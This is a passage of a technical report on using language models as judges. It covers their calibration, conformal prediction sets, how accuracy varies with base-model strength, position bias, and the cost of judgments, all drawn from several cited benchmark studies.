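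Preference training can have a stronger effect because it rewards the model for giving good answers, with no reward for accurate probabilities. Developers usually limit how far the model can move from its starting point. With the standard form of that limit, training multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by

e^((reward of A − reward of B) / β)

where a smaller β allows larger changes. Suppose A is right in 70% of cases like this one, and the model starts with a calibrated 70% for A. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average rewards are 0.7 and 0.3. With β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and the probability of A rises to 99%. A is still right only 70% of the time.

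OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report found that the model was well calibrated after its initial training on text, and that post-training made its calibration worse. This result is about token probabilities, so it doesn't show how well a model can state its confidence in words.

Judges have shown severe overconfidence too. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), verdicts from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 clustered at 90–100% confidence but were right much less often. GPT-4o's ECE was between 39 and 47 points, depending on how the researchers obtained its confidence, and Mistral-Nemo's was between 65 and 74. If a judge is overconfident throughout, an ECE of 74 points means that at least 74% of its verdicts are wrong, so the items must also have been very hard for Mistral-Nemo, or the scoring very strict.

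Hsiao found much smaller calibration errors when judges checked whether texts were faithful to their sources. With a standard prompt, the error averaged about 11 points for both the five older models and the five newer ones, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Warning the newer models that they had been overconfident in the past lowered their error by 3.6 points on average. Asking them to argue for both answers before deciding barely changed their calibration. A prompt with both additions lowered the older models' balanced accuracy by 1.8 points and raised the newer models' by 0.7.

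Hsiao also argues that stated confidence has overtaken token probabilities on recent GPT models, because its correlation with human ratings rose steadily from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, while the correlation for token probabilities fluctuated. The comparison covers only four models, and the two measures used different prompts. One prompt asked for a rating and the other for a true-or-false verdict with a percentage, so the prompts may explain part of the difference.

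A warning about overconfidence could backfire with models that are already underconfident. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. It tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, while five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from random guesses with 25% confidence. The models may behave differently when they judge than when they answer questions, as they did here.

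Further training can also improve calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared confidence targets for fine-tuning. On mathematics, targets derived from proper scoring rules (measures, like the Brier score, that reward honest probabilities) gave better calibration than the other targets tested, and better ranking of answers by how likely they were to be wrong.

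### How well current judges spot their errors

The table compares current judges on JudgeBench, using results from the study by Li and colleagues. Each judge had to pick the objectively correct answer from a pair. The LLM judges stated a probability for every label, while JEV, the decision model, returned its own probabilities. A later section covers the calibration of decision models.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC for errors |
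|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | 2 points | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | 4 points | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 6 points | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 7 points | 0.63 |
| JEV | 78.6% | 3 points | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0% | 14 points | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.0% | 14 points | 0.54 |

The two most accurate judges also have the confidence scores that best separate errors from correct answers, but accuracy doesn't reliably predict this for the other judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro is almost as accurate as Claude Sonnet 5, but its confidence is a much worse guide to its errors. GPT-4.1 mini's confidence is close to useless for identifying errors.

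Li and colleagues also report the share of each judge's errors that were made with a confidence of at least 0.9. On RewardBench, it was 21% for JEV, 41% for GPT-6 and 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On JudgeBench, it was 12%, 25% and 68% respectively. Checking only the verdicts with confidence below 0.9 would therefore miss about two thirds of Gemini's errors on JudgeBench.

The share of errors made with high confidence can make a hesitant judge look better than a more accurate one. On JudgeBench, JEV reached 0.9 confidence on only 138 of 350 pairs and was wrong on 9 of them, or 6.5%. GPT-6 reached it on about 300 pairs and was wrong on 6, or 2.0%. GPT-6's confident verdicts are more reliable on this benchmark, even though confident mistakes make up a larger share of its errors.

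Running each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities can make a judge's confidence a better guide to whether it is right, even when accuracy barely changes. If a judge gives answer X a probability of 95% in one order and 5% in the other, the average is 50%, which correctly reflects its uncertainty. On RewardBench and JudgeBench combined, averaging raised the AUROC of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.82 to 0.91 and that of Qwen3.5 27B from 0.69 to 0.83. GPT-6 gained nothing because it rarely changed its verdict when the order was swapped, and never when its confidence was 90% or higher.

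Wrong labels can make a judge look overconfident. In the relabelling check described earlier, Li and colleagues replaced 28 labels in a set of 240 HaluEval answers. This lowered GPT-6's ECE across the whole set from 12.3 points to 1.0 and JEV's from 7.0 to 1.7.

A judge's confidence is less useful for spotting errors caused by a bias, because the bias can make the wrong answer look clearly better to the judge. Among the RM-Bench judgments that JEV made with a confidence of 0.9 or more, 3.0% were wrong when the two answers had the same style, and 7.9% were wrong when the incorrect answer was more elaborate.

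#### Prose without a reference

The worst results came from 200 general chatbot responses, half of which human annotators had labelled as containing hallucinations. The judges had no source text or search tool, so they had to rely on what the base model had learned.

| Judge | Accuracy | Mean confidence | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 53.5% | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.0% | 0.94 | 0.48 |
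| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 0.96 | 0.51 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy is about 38 to 40 points, and a judge's calibration error can't be smaller than that gap. No confidence threshold would help, because the judges were as confident in their errors as in their correct verdicts.

When the same judges checked summaries against a source document, accuracy was about 69–70%, and AUROC was 0.69 for JEV and 0.72 for GPT-5.4. Having a source document may improve both accuracy and AUROC, although the texts and labels also differed. Li and colleagues didn't recheck the labels on the general responses, and some of those labels may be wrong, as some are in the other part of HaluEval. They also didn't run GPT-6 on this test, so the strongest current judges may do better.

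### When agreement is misleading

A verdict that a judge repeats in nearly every run might be more likely to be right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this idea on question answering, using about 265,000 answers collected by 53 graduate students. Each student ran every assigned question 50 times per condition. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

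Agreement between runs predicted correctness, but weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. It was least informative for GPT-4.1, the largest model in the main study. The table shows the results on GPQA, where the model's confidence is the share of runs that gave the most common answer.

| Model | Majority answer right | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Error rate on those questions | ECE |
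|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 30 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 41 points |

GPT-4.1 gave more consistent answers across runs than the smaller model, but it was no more accurate. When at least 80% of its runs agreed on an answer, that answer was wrong almost half the time. On 28% of the questions, it confidently gave a wrong answer for every student who ran them.

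This is consistent with the effect of preference training. Repeated sampling only estimates the probabilities a model already assigns to its answers, so if training has raised the probability of a wrong answer to 99%, nearly every run will repeat it. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step reduced its error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28%.

The students wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, links some of the variation on AIME to differences between prompts. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions, using one prompt and recording the model versions. Both models were right on 48%, while average agreement was 89% for GPT-4.1 and 82% for the smaller model. These models are no longer current, and none was judging other answers, so the error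 rates may not apply to today's judges.

### Rescaling the confidence figures

When the ranking is good but the percentages are wrong, a simple formula can sometimes correct them. Temperature scaling uses the same kind of temperature as sampling, but applies it to the finished probabilities:

new log-odds = old log-odds / T

A T above 1 pulls confidence towards 50%, and a T below 1 pushes it away. At T = 2, a confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1). The usual method is to choose the T that minimises log loss on a labelled sample. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. With two labels, rescaling never changes a verdict or the order of verdicts by confidence, so AUROC stays the same.

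Li and colleagues fitted a separate T to JEV's probabilities for each of three benchmarks, then tested each T on other items from the same benchmark.

| Benchmark | Labelled items used | Fitted T | A confidence of 90% becomes | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 64 | 0.65 | 97% | 0.192 | 0.216 |
| JudgeBench | 32 | 2.15 | 74% | 0.449 | 0.475 |
| HaluEval | 32 | 4.45 | 62% | 0.496 | 0.304 |

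Scaling improved JEV's probabilities on HaluEval but made them worse on RewardBench and JudgeBench, probably because the samples were too small. At JEV's usual accuracy, 64 RewardBench pairs would contain about five errors, so one or two more or fewer could change the fitted value considerably. JEV was also already well calibrated on these two benchmarks, so there was little to improve.

Even the improvement on HaluEval is doubtful, because some of the labels there are wrong. These make correct, confident verdicts count as errors, and a high T reduces the penalty for those verdicts. With the 28 labels replaced, JEV's original probabilities had an ECE of only 1.7 points across the 240 answers, so lowering a probability of 90% to 62% would probably make calibration worse.

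The three fitted values also show why one T can't work for every task. When a judge is 90% confident, it may be right 97% of the time on one task and 74% on another, so no single formula can correct the 90% for both. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested corrections fitted on one task and used on another, with thirteen judges and eight kinds of task. Platt scaling, which adds an offset to temperature scaling, did harm in 34% of these cases. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled items from the new task did harm in 9%. Afrin and Shihab also prove that unlabelled items from the new task can't guarantee calibration without further assumptions.

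Sixteen labels were enough there, although 32 and 64 failed for JEV. Most of Afrin and Shihab's judges were small models with very poor confidence figures. The average Brier score across the main transfers was 0.41 before rescaling, worse than the 0.25 that would come from giving every item 50%. Almost any softening of the confidence figures would help such a judge, while a well-calibrated one needs a much more precise fit. A fitted T is worth testing on separate labelled items before it is used.

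### Conformal prediction sets

Instead of correcting the percentages, conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A common version works as follows:

1. Collect labelled items, say 99, and run the judge on them.
2. For each item, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability the judge gave to the correct label. A high score means that the judge thought the correct label unlikely.
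3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. (In general, for n items and 90% coverage, this is number 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.)
4. For a new item, include every label whose score is no higher than that cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. For a judge that rates a summary from 1 to 5 with probabilities of 2%, 8%, 20%, 45% and 25%, the set is {3, 4, 5}. A judge whose high confidence is justified gets small sets. If a judge is often confidently wrong, the cut-off rises and the sets grow.

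The guarantee holds even for a badly calibrated judge, but it requires the new items to come from the same source as the labelled ones, so it can fail when the task or the mix of items changes. It also treats the supplied labels as correct, including any that are wrong.

A judge can satisfy the guarantee without being useful, since a set containing all five ratings always includes the correct one. Gupta and Kumar built such sets for their four judges' ratings of news summaries. On average, the sets contained about 3.0 of the five ratings for relevance, 3.9 for coherence, and 4.9 for fluency and consistency, where they ruled out almost nothing. Set size still gave some indication of how reliable an individual rating was. Different judges also tended to have larger sets on the same documents, which suggests that some documents are harder to rate.

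The 90% is also an average over all items, so it doesn't apply to each item or category. If 1% of messages are unsafe, a judge could return {safe} for every message and cover the correct label 99% of the time while missing every unsafe one. Calculating a separate cut-off for each category fixes this, but it requires labelled examples of the rare category. For 90% coverage, it needs at least nine unsafe messages. With only nine, the cut-off would be the highest score among them, so a single unusual message could make the judge include "unsafe" in almost every set.

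## How much more accurate is a stronger base model?

Voting, averaging and rescaling leave most of a judge's errors in place. A stronger base model can remove many of them, but how many depends on the task. The strongest current models are only a few points more accurate than a small model from 2025 when a careful reader can see which answer is better, but they can be almost 30 points more accurate when the judge has to solve a problem to know which answer is right.

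These figures come from Li and colleagues, who gave every LLM judge the same items and instructions. The items included 1,500 RewardBench pairs, 350 JudgeBench pairs and 3,000 HaluEval answers to check against supplied evidence. For another 150 items, replies to multiple-choice questions, the judge only had to compare the reply's final answer with a reference. Reasoning models, mostly set to low effort, could work through an item before answering, while the other models had to answer immediately.

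| Judge | Reasons first | RewardBench | HaluEval | Final answers | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | no | 89.1% | 86.1% | 84.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 90.9% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | yes | 92.2% | 89.5% | 95.3% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 92.5% | 88.9% | 92.7% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | 92.9% | 89.9% | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | yes | 92.5% | 88.4% | 96.7% | 93.1% |
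| Qwen3 32B | no | 87.5% | 84.2% | 94.0% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | no | 90.1% | 84.7% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini by 3.8 points on both RewardBench and HaluEval, and by 29.1 points on JudgeBench. It makes about a third fewer errors on RewardBench and about four fifths fewer on JudgeBench. GPT-6 Astra costs twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol but is no more accurate on either benchmark. The differences among the four newest GPT models on RewardBench could be due to chance, since the margin of error with 1,500 pairs is about ±1.3 points.

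The final answers look like an exception, because GPT-4.1 mini trails by 11 points even though the task only requires comparing two answers. It may struggle with the labels, which include "no answer" as well as "correct" and "incorrect". In a follow-up with six kinds of constructed replies, GPT-4.1 mini scored 82.9%, about what a judge would score if it always got five kinds right and the sixth wrong. In most of its errors, it confused replies that gave no answer with replies that left several answers open.

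### Size, generation and reasoning

A stronger model may be larger, newer or able to reason before it answers. The 29.1-point gain on JudgeBench mixes all three.

| Step | What changes | Gain on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-4.1 | probably size | 7.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2 | generation and reasoning, perhaps size | 17.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol | generation, perhaps size | 4.2 points |

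OpenAI doesn't publish its models' parameter counts, so the effect of size is partly a guess. More than half of the gain comes in the step from models that don't reason to models that do, but the model generation also changes in that step, so reasoning may not account for all of it.

Two Qwen models allow a cleaner comparison between an older and a newer model. Li and colleagues ran Qwen3 32B and the newer, slightly smaller Qwen3.5 27B, both without reasoning. The newer model scored 10.5 points higher on JudgeBench, 2.6 higher on RewardBench and 0.5 higher on HaluEval, so better training can outweigh a modest difference in size.

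Reasoning seems to matter about as much. Qwen3.6 27B, at its default reasoning setting, was right on 87.5% of the JudgeBench pairs for which it returned a valid reply. Qwen3.8 27B, a later model of the same size, was right on 76.2% at low reasoning effort. Qwen3.6 returned no valid reply on about 60 pairs, which may have been harder than average, but it would have reached about 81% overall even by guessing on those.

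### Verdicts that can be read off the text

Li and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to differences in what the judge must do to reach a verdict. Sometimes it only has to read the text, for example to check whether a reply refuses a harmful request. At other times it has to solve the problem itself or trace what a program does.

One JudgeBench question about a falling parachutist shows the difference. The parachutist has a mass m of 80 kg and a drag coefficient k of 0.27, and the judge needs to know how far they fall before reaching 95% of their terminal speed. If air resistance grows with the square of the speed, the speed v after falling a distance h from rest satisfies

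v² = (terminal speed)² × (1 − e^(−2kh/m))

Setting v to 95% of the terminal speed gives

h = −(m / 2k) × ln(1 − 0.95²) = 345 metres

One answer chose the correct 345 metres after a flawed derivation, and the other arrived at 270 metres. JEV gave the wrong answer a probability of 91%, while GPT-6 gave the right one 94%. Close reading could mislead a judge that doesn't do the calculation, because the right answer contains visible mistakes. Clearer instructions didn't help much either. When Li and colleagues told JEV to prioritise the correctness of the final answer, its accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 78.6% to 79.4%, which is within the margin of error.

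Their breakdown by skill compares JEV with GPT-6. JEV is an imperfect stand-in for a weak LLM because it writes no text and its size is unknown, but its accuracy on JudgeBench is between GPT-4.1's and GPT-5.2's.

| Skill | Items | JEV | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging chat quality | 1,272 | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Preferring a refusal of a harmful request | 1,209 | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| Preferring an answer to a harmless request | 792 | 88.3% | 89.9% |
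| Checking an answer against evidence | 3,000 | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Expert knowledge | 143 | 83.9% | 90.9% |
| Instruction following | 355 | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Code | 1,302 | 78.8% | 91.7% |
| Mathematics | 1,179 | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| Logic puzzles | 98 | 68.4% | 95.9% |

The two judges are within about two points of each other on the first four skills, and GPT-6 leads by 7 to 28 points on the rest. The gap also varies within a subject, such as coding. On RewardBench's code pairs, where the bug is visible in the text, JEV scored 100% and GPT-6 scored 99.3%. On JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs, where the judge has to work out whether a program is correct, JEV scored 76.2% and GPT-6 scored 97.6%.

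A stronger model also made little difference when Li and colleagues tested LLMs as judges. GPT-4.1 mini matched 69.0% of the labels when checking summaries against a source document, and GPT-5.4 matched 69.3%. Both were close to guessing on general chatbot responses without a source, where better reading or reasoning can't make up for facts that the model hasn't learned.

The distinction is less clear for instruction following. JEV matched GPT-6 on LLMBar's natural pairs but trailed by 18.2 points on pairs in which the wrong answer responds to a similar but different instruction. It also trailed by 15 points on 80 pairs from IFEval, a test of explicit formatting requirements. In both cases the text contains everything needed to judge the answers, but checking a requirement such as a minimum word count still takes several steps. A stronger model can therefore help even on a task that looks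 like plain reading.

Wrong labels may also hide part of the benefit of a stronger base model. In the relabelling check described earlier, GPT-6's lead over JEV on 400 RewardBench pairs grew from 1.3 to 3.0 points. GPT-6's low score on chat quality may therefore be due more to the labels than to the model.

### Where the gap lies by difficulty

Li and colleagues also grouped the items from RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval by how many of the 13 other LLM judges got them wrong.

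| Other judges that were wrong | Items | JEV | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,286 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| 1–2 | 639 | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| 3–5 | 359 | 71.9% | 85.0% |
| 6–9 | 255 | 40.8% | 56.1% |
| 10–13 | 311 | 9.6% | 9.6% |

Nearly all of GPT-6's advantage comes from the 614 items that 3 to 9 of the other judges got wrong, about 13% of the total. On the JudgeBench items in the two middle groups, GPT-6 led by 28.9 and 42.2 points. On two thirds of all items, all 13 judges were right, so a stronger model could improve accuracy very little. The overall benefit of an upgrade therefore depends heavily on how many moderately hard items a workload contains.

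This pattern is partly a result of the method. If 13 judges all get an item right, another judge will almost certainly get it right too, so the gap has to appear on items that at least one of them got wrong. The 13 judges also include five other GPT models, whose mistakes may resemble GPT-6's. In the hardest group, many of the labels are questionable.

### Why the newest model may show no gain

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored 93.1% on JudgeBench, but the benchmark can no longer separate the best models well because it leaves little room to score higher. GPT-6 Astra got 24 pairs wrong according to the supplied labels. Li and colleagues rechecked these pairs and confirmed only 5 as errors. In 2 others the label was wrong, and in the remaining 17 the checkers couldn't name a single better answer, often because both were acceptable. A stronger judge could reliably gain only about 1.4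 points, by getting the 5 confirmed errors right.

The earlier gains are probably also larger on JudgeBench than they would be on ordinary traffic. Its questions, which GPT-4o answered inconsistently, are near the limit of what a 2024 model could do, so models of similar strength struggle with them while much stronger ones find most of them easy.

Li and colleagues later ran JEV and GPT-6 on 400 pairs from PPE, a benchmark of answers that a program can check. GPT-6 led by 10 points, compared with 14.6 on JudgeBench. Its lead was 15 points on graduate-level science questions and 8.7 on mathematics, but JEV was slightly ahead on MMLU-Pro questions. Each of these three comparisons used only 80 pairs.

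### Do other comparisons agree?

Norman and colleagues found the same contrast between benchmarks with 21 judges and different prompts.

| Benchmark | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.376 (GPT-5.4-mini) | 0.511 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| RewardBench | 0.616 (Qwen 3 8B) | 0.898 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| JudgeBench | 0.271 (Mixtral 8x22B) | 0.875 (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The range of accuracy on JudgeBench is 4.5 times as wide as on MT-Bench. People often disagree about the answers on MT-Bench, so choosing the strongest model has limited value for predicting ordinary preferences.

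A newer model isn't always a better judge. GPT-5.4-mini came out in March 2026, almost a year after GPT-4.1-mini, but had a lower kappa on MT-Bench (0.376 against 0.432) and on JudgeBench (0.372 against 0.466). The study limited reasoning, which may have put the newer model at a disadvantage.

Settings can reverse the order of two models. On JudgeBench, GPT-5.4 scored 81.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% in the study by Norman and colleagues. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 90.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.4%. Both studies used 350 pairs, so chance is unlikely to explain such large differences between the studies. Reasoning settings probably explain part of them, and a leaderboard score may not hold for a judge that runs with a different prompt or less reasoning.

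#### A threshold at 32 billion parameters?

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models, most of which are now old, on 534 items from eight tasks, such as spotting illegal advice, personal information or statements that could damage a brand. They concluded that strong agreement with human labels comes mostly from models with at least 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 0.96.

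The 32-billion figure is at most a loose guide. Eight models with downloadable weights passed the initial screening, and five of them were smaller than that, including Qwen2.5 7B. However, models with up to 9 billion parameters needed an F1 of only 0.85 to pass, while larger ones needed more than 0.9. This may be why the 9-billion version of Gemma 2 passed and the 27-billion version failed. One person provided all the labels, and some tasks had few items, such as 34 for detecting successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules).

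These tasks mostly involve reading, which may be why fairly small models did well. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation, since it scored only 66.7% on JudgeBench in the study by Norman and colleagues. (The choice of questions puts it at a special disadvantage there.)

In Biskupski and Kleber's tests, models with at least 32 billion parameters gained most from a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, while most smaller ones did better with simpler prompts. Larger models also explained their verdicts better. Depending on the prompt, 80–86% of Qwen2.5 7B's explanations were high quality, compared with up to 98% for GPT-4o and QwQ 32B. Some of Qwen2.5 7B's explanations didn't match its verdict, which matters if a person relies on them to review a decision.

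#### When the disagreement is about priorities

A stronger base model may help less when judges disagree about what makes an answer good. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 judges with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The judges compared 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 datasets, many of which had no objectively correct choice. On average, they agreed with the datasets' labels 66.5% of the time.

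Each judge also compared the responses on 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on an average of 85.9% of these narrower comparisons, excluding two judges that were strongly affected by the order of the responses. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which workout plan was better, although all of them rated the same plan as more specific. Some disagreements over the winner seem to arise because judges give different weight to qualities they rate the same way.

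Cao and colleagues tested this by learning new weights for the 87 qualities from labelled pairs, without changing the models. This raised Qwen3.5 4B's agreement with the labels from 63.8% to 69.5%. The 27-billion-parameter version reached 70.8% without the adjustment, so matching the intended priorities improved agreement almost as much as using a model nearly seven times larger.

The judges agreed much less about qualities they might have to work out. When they chose different winners, they agreed 66.0% of the time on which final answer was more correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy, compared with 91.5% on harmfulness. However, they agreed 89.2% of the time on which response contained more hallucinations, which doesn't fit the pattern.

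### Is there a scaling law for judging?

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from quantities such as its number of parameters. To find one for judging, researchers would need to test many sizes of the same model on the same task.

Yang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of the smallest and largest.

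| Task | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar: which answer follows the instruction | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Chatbot Arena: which answer users prefer | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| PandaLM: which answer is better, on varied instructions | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict: grade a technical answer on three levels | 59.5% | 53.0% |

The larger model was much more accurate on LLMBar and somewhat more accurate on Chatbot Arena. It scored slightly lower on the other two tasks, but those differences could be due to chance. Most of the gain on LLMBar came from the first increase in size, from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which raised accuracy to 61.7%.

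Yang and colleagues compared each model size with the next and corrected for the number of tests. The only statistically reliable improvement was from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. Accuracy may still improve beyond that size, because several gains too small to detect individually can add up to a real one. On LLMBar, accuracy rose by another 6 points from 4 to 32 billion parameters.

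They also compared four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. No release was reliably better than the one before it, and neighbouring releases differed by at most 2.2 points. This doesn't conflict with the 10.5-point gain between Qwen generations on JudgeBench, because the MiniMax releases were closer together and none of the tasks resembled JudgeBench.

The Qwen3.5 models in the study by Cao and colleagues improved more evenly with size. Their agreement with the labels was 63.8% at 4 billion parameters, 66.7% at 9 billion and 70.8% at 27 billion. Both steps are gains of about 2.5 points per doubling in size, which is consistent with a scaling law. But three sizes of one model are far too few to establish one, and the Qwen3 results on PandaLM show no gain over a wider range of sizes.

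Even a well-supported formula would apply only to one task and one model family. Qwen3.5 27B beats the larger Qwen3 32B, so parameter count can't predict accuracy across generations. Accuracy also has to level off as it approaches the limit set by wrong or disputed labels, as it is already doing on JudgeBench.

### Is a stronger judge also steadier and less biased?

Stronger judges are usually much less sensitive to the order of the answers. The table shows flip rates from the study by Li and colleagues.

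| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.7% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.7% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.5% | 0.9% |

GPT-6 flips slightly less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, on 3 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs instead of 11. The largest drop in flips is again between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, which differ in both generation and use of reasoning. It makes sense that flips and errors fall together, since a judge that can't work out the right answer is more likely to choose based on the order of the answers.

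The improvement isn't steady in every family. On JudgeBench, the flip rate fell from 34.9% for Qwen3 32B to 17.7% for Qwen3.5 27B, then rose to 26.3% for Qwen3.8 27B (22.1% counting only pairs with two valid replies). When Qwen3.5 was inconsistent, it usually chose whichever answer came first, whereas Qwen3.8 usually chose whichever came second. A correction for position bias tuned to one version could therefore make the next version worse.

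Yang and colleagues found that stronger judges flipped less often on LLMBar too. The flip rate was 32.0% for Qwen3 1.7B and between 11.7% and 14.7% for the four MiniMax models. Bias towards answers padded with harmless filler, as they measured it, fell from 0.547 to about 0.13. Across all eight models, accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.96. But these models come from only two families, so other differences between the families could explain much of the correlation. The newest MiniMax model also had the highest flip rate of the four MiniMax models.

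Stronger models don't always have less position bias. Norman and colleagues measured it at 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.013 for the less accurate GPT-5.4-mini. Flips in opposite directions can cancel out in this measure, so the smaller model isn't necessarily more consistent.

A stronger model doesn't reliably give more repeatable answers. When Biskupski and Kleber ran the same requests five times at temperature zero, smaller models such as Gemma 2 9B were slightly more consistent than GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Every combination of model and prompt was at least 95.5% consistent across runs.

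The evidence is mixed on whether stronger judges are less sensitive to how the instructions are worded. Yang and colleagues found that stronger judges gave more stable results across a few prompts on LLMBar, but Bellibatlu and colleagues found that parameter count didn't predict stability within a single model family. These findings can both be true if other differences between families, such as training, matter more than size. A larger version of the same model may therefore be no less sensitive to wording.

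Misleading style affects even the strongest judges when they can't check the answer by deriving it. On RM-Bench, GPT-6 lost little accuracy overall when the wrong answer was more elaborate, but the effect differed greatly between subjects. In mathematics, it scored 96.3% when the two answers had the same style and 96.6% when the wrong one was more elaborate. On chat questions, its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 77.4%.

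## What does the extra accuracy cost in money and time?

Most providers charge for a judgment by the token, with one price for the text a model reads and a higher price for the text it writes. They bill reasoning as written text. One judgment therefore costs

cost = input tokens × input price + (verdict tokens + reasoning tokens) × output price

Suppose a request is 800 tokens, or about 600 words, and the verdict is 40 tokens. The table compares a cheap model that answers immediately with a flagship that first reasons for 60 tokens. The flagship's prices come from the November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and the cheap model's come from a list OpenAI published in September.

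| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Input price per million tokens | $0.10 | $8 |
| Output price per million tokens | $0.50 | $40 |
| Cost of 800 input tokens | $0.00008 | $0.0064 |
| Cost of verdict and reasoning | $0.00002 (40 tokens) | $0.0040 (100 tokens) |
| One judgment | $0.0001 | $0.0104 |
| One million judgments | $100 | $10,400 |

The flagship costs 104 times as much. Its token prices are 80 times as high, and its reasoning accounts for the remaining factor of 1.3. Anthropic lists the same two prices for its flagship on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

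Sixty reasoning tokens is short but realistic for an easy item. If the requests Li and colleagues sent to GPT-6 Astra were about 800 tokens long, the fee they measured at low reasoning effort implies about 80 output tokens per judgment. A judge that reasons for 2,000 tokens would cost 8.8 cents per judgment, or $88,000 per million judgments, with 93% of that spent on output.

Developers can cap the cost by limiting how many tokens a judge may write. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) calculates the maximum cost of a set of judgments by putting this limit into the formula in place of the actual output. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the output for one GPT-6.2 Astra verdict would cost at most 33 cents.

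### Discounts for repeated text and for waiting

A judge usually gets the same instructions with every item. With prompt caching, the provider stores the processed instructions and charges less when a later request starts with the same text. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists storing text for five minutes at 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back at a tenth of the normal price or less. Sending the same text twice then costs at most 1.35 times the normal price of sending it once, compared with 2 times without caching, so caching saves money from the second request. Storing text for an hour costs twice the normal price and saves money from the third request.

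Caching saves more when more of the request repeats. If 100 of the 800 tokens in the example above are instructions, caching lowers the cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra judgment by only about 7%. The saving is much larger when a judge checks short messages against a long policy. With a 5,000-token policy, a 300-token message and 100 output tokens, a judgment costs 4.6 cents without caching and 0.84 cents with it, ignoring the one-off charge for storing the policy.

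Users can also save money by waiting longer for results. Anthropic charges half price for requests it can process in batches, and OpenAI also has a half-price tier. Both let users combine the discount with caching, which would bring the policy example down to 0.42 cents. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests that may take up to two hours, and 40% off those that may take up to eight.

Fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 doubles the price for up to 2.5 times the speed. Whether that is worth paying for depends on the job. Ratings of yesterday's chatbot replies can wait eight hours, but a filter has to approve each reply before the user sees it.

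### Measured fees and delays

Li and colleagues measured fees and delays on 120 judgments per judge, 40 each from RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval. They calculated the fees at September 2026 prices, counting reasoning tokens and applying caching discounts.

| Judge | Reasons first | Fee per 1,000 judgments | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | no | $0.39 | 0.55 s |
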